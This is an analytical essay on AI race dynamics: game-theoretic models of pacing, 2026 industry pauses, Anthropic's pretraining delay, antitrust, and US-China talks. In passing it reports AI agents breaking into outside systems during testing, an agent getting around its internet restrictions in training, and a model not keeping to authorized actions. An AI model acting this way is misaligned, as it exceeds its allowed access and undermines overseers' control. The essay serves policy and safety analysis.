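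A constant hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster within one unit of time, which could be a year or a decade. Two firms facing a hazard of 0.4 would race, despite a 33% chance of disaster in each unit. They accept this risk because they can lose only their own future profits, which is another capped loss. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. Even with their losses capped, though, the firms become more careful as the danger grows.

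Faster safety work also favors pacing. Although it makes racing less dangerous too, it reduces the growth that a firm gives up by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4.

Cooperation can still be unsafe. For some values in the middle region, firms that can reward and punish each other earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

### Why a leader may not slow down alone

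Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle region, and the leader is exactly at the safety level with a small lead of 0.1. Fudenberg and Koh assume a discount rate of 3 and measure payoffs in units of the leader's initial profit. Racing is worth 0.345 to the leader. If the leader paces until its rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets only 0.340, because it has given up its lead for a short period of safety.

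If the rival began pacing once it caught up, the leader would get about 0.370. Slowing down is therefore the better choice if the leader thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to pace. The leader needs little trust here because the hazard is close to the upper cutoff.

At a constant hazard of 0.6, the leader would race even if it knew its rival would slow down, because racing would be worth 0.385 and slowing down 0.370. With a lead of 0.1, slowing down becomes worthwhile only at a hazard of about 0.7, whereas firms that are level would prefer to slow down together at any hazard above 0.5. A company that is ahead therefore has a reason to refuse a deal it would accept if it were level.

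### Hidden models

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how far ahead they are. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model by assuming that a firm's progress becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and safety, only after a lag of L. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out and can respond by racing.

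Under their formula, with the figures above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than about 0.6 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the lag can be no longer than 0.09. Hidden progress therefore undermines pacing most when the danger is barely high enough to justify it. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, the firms can sustain pacing at any lag, because they wouldn't benefit from racing even in secret.

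Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from letting outsiders see their unreleased models. They suggest "embedded evaluators", independent experts who work inside a company, and give the testing organization METR as an example.

### From February to September

In February Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, says Anthropic also pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Its author had called this "a pledge that never has to be kept". Both positions make sense in the model because, if two firms are level and one keeps racing, the other cannot lower the frontier by slowing down.

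In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. That month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached other organizations during testing. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

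On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedded evaluators at each company, then coordination between companies in democratic countries, and eventually an international arrangement including China. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too, as Alberto Romero describes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The American and Chinese governments were much less welcoming.

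On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then paused the training and testing of its most capable models. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorized it to do.

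### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model. On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that the company had moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, at least six weeks later than planned. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

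Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety and security projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Much of this work protects against thieves copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on more capable successors, though it may use it for safety work. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

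The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 could be large. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. If new frontier models arrived that often, a 14-day wait would cover less than a third of the time between them. With a 60-day wait, the next model would arrive before researchers could use the previous one for development. Either way, researchers could still use older models, so the company would lose only the advantage of the newest one.

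A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own. They called for limits on how far AI can surpass people, which the industry could relax as safeguards improved. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

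In their essays, Amodei calls for a law that would let regulators block training or release, while OpenAI proposes standards that companies would agree on among themselves. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

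### What restraint costs

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google did not slow down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents.

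Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing shows why a lead over competitors matters. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If the share was the same in the third quarter, those models brought in more than $13 billion of the company's $17 billion in revenue. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" without such measures.

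On the developer platform Vercel, freely downloadable models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received almost two thirds of the money spent there. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that downloadable models are only about four months behind the best models that companies don't offer for download, so a six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead.

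Anthropic also has bills to pay whether or not it has a new model to sell. By the end of September it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Its customers mostly pay for what they use, so its revenue can fall while these costs stay the same.

None of this shows how much the delay cost. Older models keep earning money, and postponing pretraining affects sales only when the new model would have been ready. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei also acknowledged that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up some of the lost time. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", but does not appear to have given a figure.

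Investors did not clearly react badly to Anthropic's delay. The company was worth $2 trillion on 19 November, the day it listed, but its value then fell to about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. On 30 November its shares were up about 11% by early afternoon, Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports. That rise is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay, because a major stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

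### Did rivals slow down in return?

Rivals matched the less demanding commitments. OpenAI quickly copied the promise to admit evaluators, but by 3 December no major rival appeared to have announced a delay in response to Anthropic's delay. OpenAI paused in September, soon after Amodei's first essay, but the pause followed a security incident, so it doesn't show that one company's restraint led to another's.

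OpenAI also made rapid progress in 2026, despite its pauses. Its own figures show pretraining improving much faster that year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The figures include an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

It is too early to judge whether Anthropic's six-week delay will encourage its rivals to slow down, because they had little chance to notice it before 30 November. Anthropic had mentioned it in the prospectus on 26 October, but only as a delay of "more than a month" in a long section on risks.

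The delay is hard to place in one region of the model. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival keeps racing. In the middle region, a leader might do the same because it hopes its rival will follow. Anthropic's managers may also care about other people, whom the model leaves out.

Anthropic also changed the speed of safety work, which the model holds fixed. If the extra staff raised g from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs would fall to 0.4 and 0.8, so only pacing would be stable at a constant hazard of 0.9. But this assumes that safety work protects both firms equally. Alignment research might do so if Anthropic published it, but better security for Anthropic's weights does not make OpenAI's models safer.

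### Who could check?

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm the delay. Its own documents are the only source for the original date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough to start. The Tech Trenches post still concludes that the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is a good reason to believe in the delay, but it doesn't help a rival find out when training resumes.

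Embedded evaluators could do that if companies let them see enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that the companies have done useful things but have not given evaluators the full "employee-like access" they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Partial access would shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model only for the work that evaluators can see.

Pacing also needs a way to tell when AI has become too capable for the available safeguards. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. Companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they had better ways to monitor their models.

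OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.69 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

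However, perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, although it came almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress. Companies also use different test data, and OpenAI's scores come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. Google DeepMind researchers and Microsoft's AI chief expressed doubts, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

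Fudenberg and Koh generously assume that both firms know exactly where the safety level is. In the laboratory experiments on shared thresholds, uncertainty of about 7% in either direction was enough to stop every group from removing the danger. The real uncertainty is probably much greater, because Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which scores.

### Other reasons for the pauses

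Security incidents explain OpenAI's pauses better than a strategy of mutual restraint does. After an agent has escaped its controls, a company has to repair them whatever its rivals are doing. Pausing still had disadvantages for OpenAI, and it may have paused for longer than its own interests required, but the model of pacing isn't needed to explain why it paused.

Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's six-week delay. But better security would be worth paying for even if he cared only about profit. Anyone who stole the weights would get a frontier model almost for free, and Anthropic could lose its lead and much of its revenue. At least part of the delay therefore looks like ordinary protection of a valuable asset.

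Publicity is another possible motive. Some readers dismissed Amodei's September essay as marketing for the stock market listing, and he presented the six-week delay as safety leadership only after the shares had begun trading. The company had also kept releasing products throughout the autumn. But in October Amodei had written that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June and gave up a large part of its lead. If that is accurate, Anthropic had already given up more for caution than it is likely to lose from the six-week delay, and with much less publicity.

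The prospectus is a better guide to how much restraint investors should expect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that Anthropic would not slow frontier development alone, and that its business would lose to rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI. The prospectus also disclosed the pretraining delay, so Anthropic was willing to slow down alone for a few weeks, but apparently not for as long as safety might require.

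### Regulatory capture

Critics have long suspected that AI companies want regulation because it would hurt their competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought Clark and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei were sincere, but a sincere company can still benefit from a law that keeps competitors out.

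Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a stronger version of the objection after Amodei's second essay. Large companies can afford the lawyers needed to comply with complicated rules and can influence how officials write them. He also complained that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI without saying anything about how to control the regulators, who would have the power to shut it down.

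In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that paces itself loses its lead, because the follower races until it catches up. A law that stopped every company where it was would preserve the lead. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, would let smaller companies catch up. Requiring every developer to pay for expensive audits would make it harder for smaller companies to do so.

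Amodei opposes a federal law that would prevent states from setting stricter safety rules, and says that complying with regulations should not shield a company from lawsuits. An incumbent that wanted only to protect itself would probably want the opposite on both points. These positions make pure self-interest a less likely motive, but they don't answer Le Pogam's worry about who would supervise the supervisors.

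### Antitrust law

Companies that agree to slow down together may also break American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. An agreement to delay better products could look like one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

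A good motive is not a sufficient defense to an antitrust charge. In 1978 an engineering society argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerously cheap work. The Court rejected the argument because antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide that competition is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down might argue that they were preventing a disaster, not fixing prices, but they would be taking a legal risk.

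Customers could also lose out, because companies under less pressure from their rivals might stop cutting prices. The price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, according to the research firm Morningstar.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme in which, if one company discovered a dangerous ability, others would also pause related work. They considered versions based on public pressure, a private agreement, a shared auditor and a legal requirement, and identified antitrust law as a major obstacle. A private agreement is the version most exposed to antitrust law, which generally allows a company to slow down on its own, even in response to a rival slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain restraint in equilibrium without a contract if they can observe each other and expect the restraint to continue.

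In practice, companies would probably want to discuss where the limits are and how to check them, and those discussions raise antitrust problems. OpenAI's plan for standards agreed between companies is more vulnerable to this problem than Amodei's plan for a law. Congress could set the limits itself or exempt narrow safety agreements from antitrust rules. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that it may be best to start with domestic regulation. American law could bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the same time, but it would leave companies in China free to keep racing.

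## The United States and China in the AI race

Opponents of American limits on AI often object that China would keep developing it. The strength of this objection depends on what each government thinks it would gain by building AGI first and how dangerous it thinks a rushed system would be.

### RAND's two-country model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B. At equal speeds, each has a 50% chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected harm from misuse, loss of control or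 war.

Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt, which RAND calls a coordination game, if c is larger. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. The left side is then 0.2 × 80, or 16.

| Shared cost (c) | Both cautious | It accelerates alone | Both accelerate | Only its rival accelerates |
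| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 50 | 34 |
| 30 | 60 | 46 | 30 | 14 |

When c is 10, each country accelerates regardless of what the other does. When c is 30, a country should be cautious if it thinks its rival is more than 53% (16 divided by 30) likely to be cautious too. If c were 160, that threshold would fall to 10%.

In RAND's model, accelerating remains the best reply to a rival that accelerates, however large c is, for the same reason as in Tan's cancellation argument. This result depends on the questionable assumption that both countries suffer the full harm if either accelerates, even if the cautious one builds AGI first. If only a reckless winner caused the harm, caution would be the better reply to a reckless rival once c passed about 53.

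Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, earning smaller returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose c is 10 and each country earns 3 per round if both are cautious, 1 if both accelerate, and 5 if it accelerates alone. If they had to pick one pace and keep it, both would accelerate. But if each threatens to accelerate forever once the other does, caution is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 61%. A country gains from accelerating alone mainly when AGI arrives before its rival can react.

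The threat works only if each country can see what the other is doing, and the model assumes that it can. The model also assumes that both governments agree on the danger. If Washington put c at 30 and Beijing put it at 10, Beijing would accelerate regardless, and Washington, knowing this, would accelerate too.

### When a moratorium serves both countries

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each country's own interest. The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, models two countries, a front-runner and a laggard, that each either race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and both countries lose C in a catastrophe. The winner's system is certain to be safe if the winner paused, but has only an 85% chance of being safe if it raced.

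Racing also makes a country faster. When the two countries are level and the outcome depends closely on capability, a country that races against a paused rival wins 82% of the time. The table applies the paper's formulas to find how large C must be before both countries pause.

| Situation | Mutual pause is stable | Mutual pause is the only stable outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level, winner takes all (W = 1) | Above 1.6 | Above 8.9 |
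| Level, smaller advantage (W = 0.7) | Above 0.8 | Above 5.9 |
| Level, W = 1, winner harder to predict | Above 0.8 | Above 2.2 |
| Front-runner would win 88% of equal races, W = 1 | Above 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

In the first row, a mutual pause is stable if the catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and extinction would presumably be far worse than that. If the catastrophe is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each country still races if it expects the other to race. Above 8.9, each country pauses even if it expects the other to race, because in this model a cautious country that wins prevents the catastrophe.

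The last row is relevant to American policy, which tries to preserve a lead over China. A country with a large lead has little reason to race, but the laggard has more, because racing is its best hope of catching up. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. Above 3.6, both pause, and neither has to trust the other, because the front-runner would pause in any case.

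These thresholds are uncertain because they depend on a 15% risk figure that is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. The same figure also determines how much speed a racer gains. If racing brought the same speed at a risk of only 5%, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to 6.8. A "pause" in this model also still ends with one country building a safe superintelligence, so the model doesn't cover a moratorium that lasts because nobody ever learns how to build one safely.

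Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly believe that C is high, and cite polls, safety summits and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That evidence is dated, as Trump rescinded the order soon after he returned to office. Two members of the team also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain a rival without trusting it. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutually assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes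 the great powers' position.

The sabotage could begin with spying and covert hacking that spoils a training run. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data center's power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What each side watches for | Missile launches, which satellites and radar detect in minutes | A project nearing superintelligence, which spies must infer from chips, electricity use and stolen information |
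| What triggers a response | An attack, or a warning of one | Progress on a system that has not yet harmed anyone |
| Who can respond | The country under attack, if enough of its weapons survive | A rival that the project has not yet overtaken |
| Result of a false alarm | Possibly a nuclear war | A ruined training run, and possibly retaliation |

The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is in one respect easier to believe than a nuclear threat, because a government that corrupts a rival's training run may suffer very little, while a leader who starts a nuclear war destroys his own country. But the government has to act before the rival finishes building a superintelligence. Nuclear submarines let a country wait until it is sure of an attack, but a country has no comparable protection once its rival controls a superintelligence.

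Suppose that sabotage always works but has a 2% chance of starting a war, which would be ten times as bad for the saboteur as losing the race. Sabotage is then the better choice if the rival's project has more than a 20% chance of succeeding. A government that mistakes a 10% chance for 30% would attack a project it should have left alone, while the opposite mistake would lead it to do nothing when sabotage was the better choice.

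Critics doubt that any government could estimate such a chance, because a new algorithm needs no new building and satellites would miss it. Hendrycks and his coauthors can reply that AI companies are much easier to spy on than a nuclear weapons laboratory, because they connect their data centers to networks and employ thousands of people. They also suggest AI-assisted inspections to reassure rivals about ordinary projects.

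Sabotage may also delay a project without ending it. If a state values superintelligence at ten times what it would spend on the attempt, it will go ahead unless it expects sabotage to stop it more than 90% of the time. A company can keep copies of its work and restart elsewhere. Repeated attacks might still slow the project enough to make it pointless, but each attack would risk war.

The danger of escalation seems to me the most serious objection. Bombing a data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an act of war against a nuclear power. The proposal's answer is that a state facing permanent subordination might attack anyway, so governments should agree in advance on which responses count as limited and build data centers far from cities. Those measures would help, but they don't settle where the red line lies. Launch on warning at least has a defined trigger, an incoming missile.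 AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and no single step separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance.

### Is there a race to win?

All of these proposals assume that the first country to finish gains a large advantage. Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute this in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They write that the space race ended with the Moon landing, but AI is a continuing competition with no finish line, in which a lead is temporary.

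Leads in AI are temporary because knowledge spreads, so developing AI faster can also speed up a rival. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it kept the methods secret, but rivals learned that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a competitor's model. Anthropic says three Chinese companies did this with its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

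In RAND's terms, leaks raise B, the payoff from coming second. If B rises from 20 to 60 in the earlier example, the gain from accelerating alone falls from 16 to 8. That is below c, which is still 10, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt even though the catastrophe is no worse.

American officials take the opposite view. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if the United States paused for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, has said that in military AI "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's leading Democrat, shares the concern about losing and thinks that a country that falls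 behind on AI will fall behind in everything.

The best argument on this side is that recursive self-improvement could widen a lead of a few months until nobody can close it. Arbel and Tokson answer that returns usually diminish and that limits on chips and electricity would slow the leader, so a rival would catch up once its own systems could improve themselves. Nobody knows whether they are right. Even a temporary lead could matter, since a country could do great damage with a few months of overwhelming superiority. Arbel and Tokson accept that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by using it to disable its rival, but they call that conquest and think politicians who mean this by winning should say so.

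They seem to me right about ordinary commercial AI and less convincing about superintelligence. But governments act on what they believe winning is worth. If Washington and Beijing both think that winning is decisive, each will behave as the prisoner's dilemma predicts and take the other's spending as proof that the race is real.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

Trump and Xi have agreed to talk about AI risks, but they have not agreed to slow AI development. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

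Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. After OpenAI's agents broke into websites this year, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how either government would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). An investor quoted in the same article says the channel needs a definition of an "incident" and a named person at each end. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, also called for the next round of talks to settle which escapes of AI models from human control a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

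The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

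VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit permission, and the understanding may not cover such weapons. A foreign government also has no obvious way to tell whether a person or a program approved an attack.

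Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he also said "we have to watch it". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. In the moratorium model, a wider lead would make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

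The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place. Bessent had expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that they should discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

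Comparing test results could still help if it brought the two governments closer to agreement on the danger, because in RAND's model both accelerate if either thinks the danger is small. A limit on speed would require much more. Inspectors could count chips and measure a large data center's electricity use, but those figures would not reveal a better algorithm or show whether a company had skipped its safety tests.
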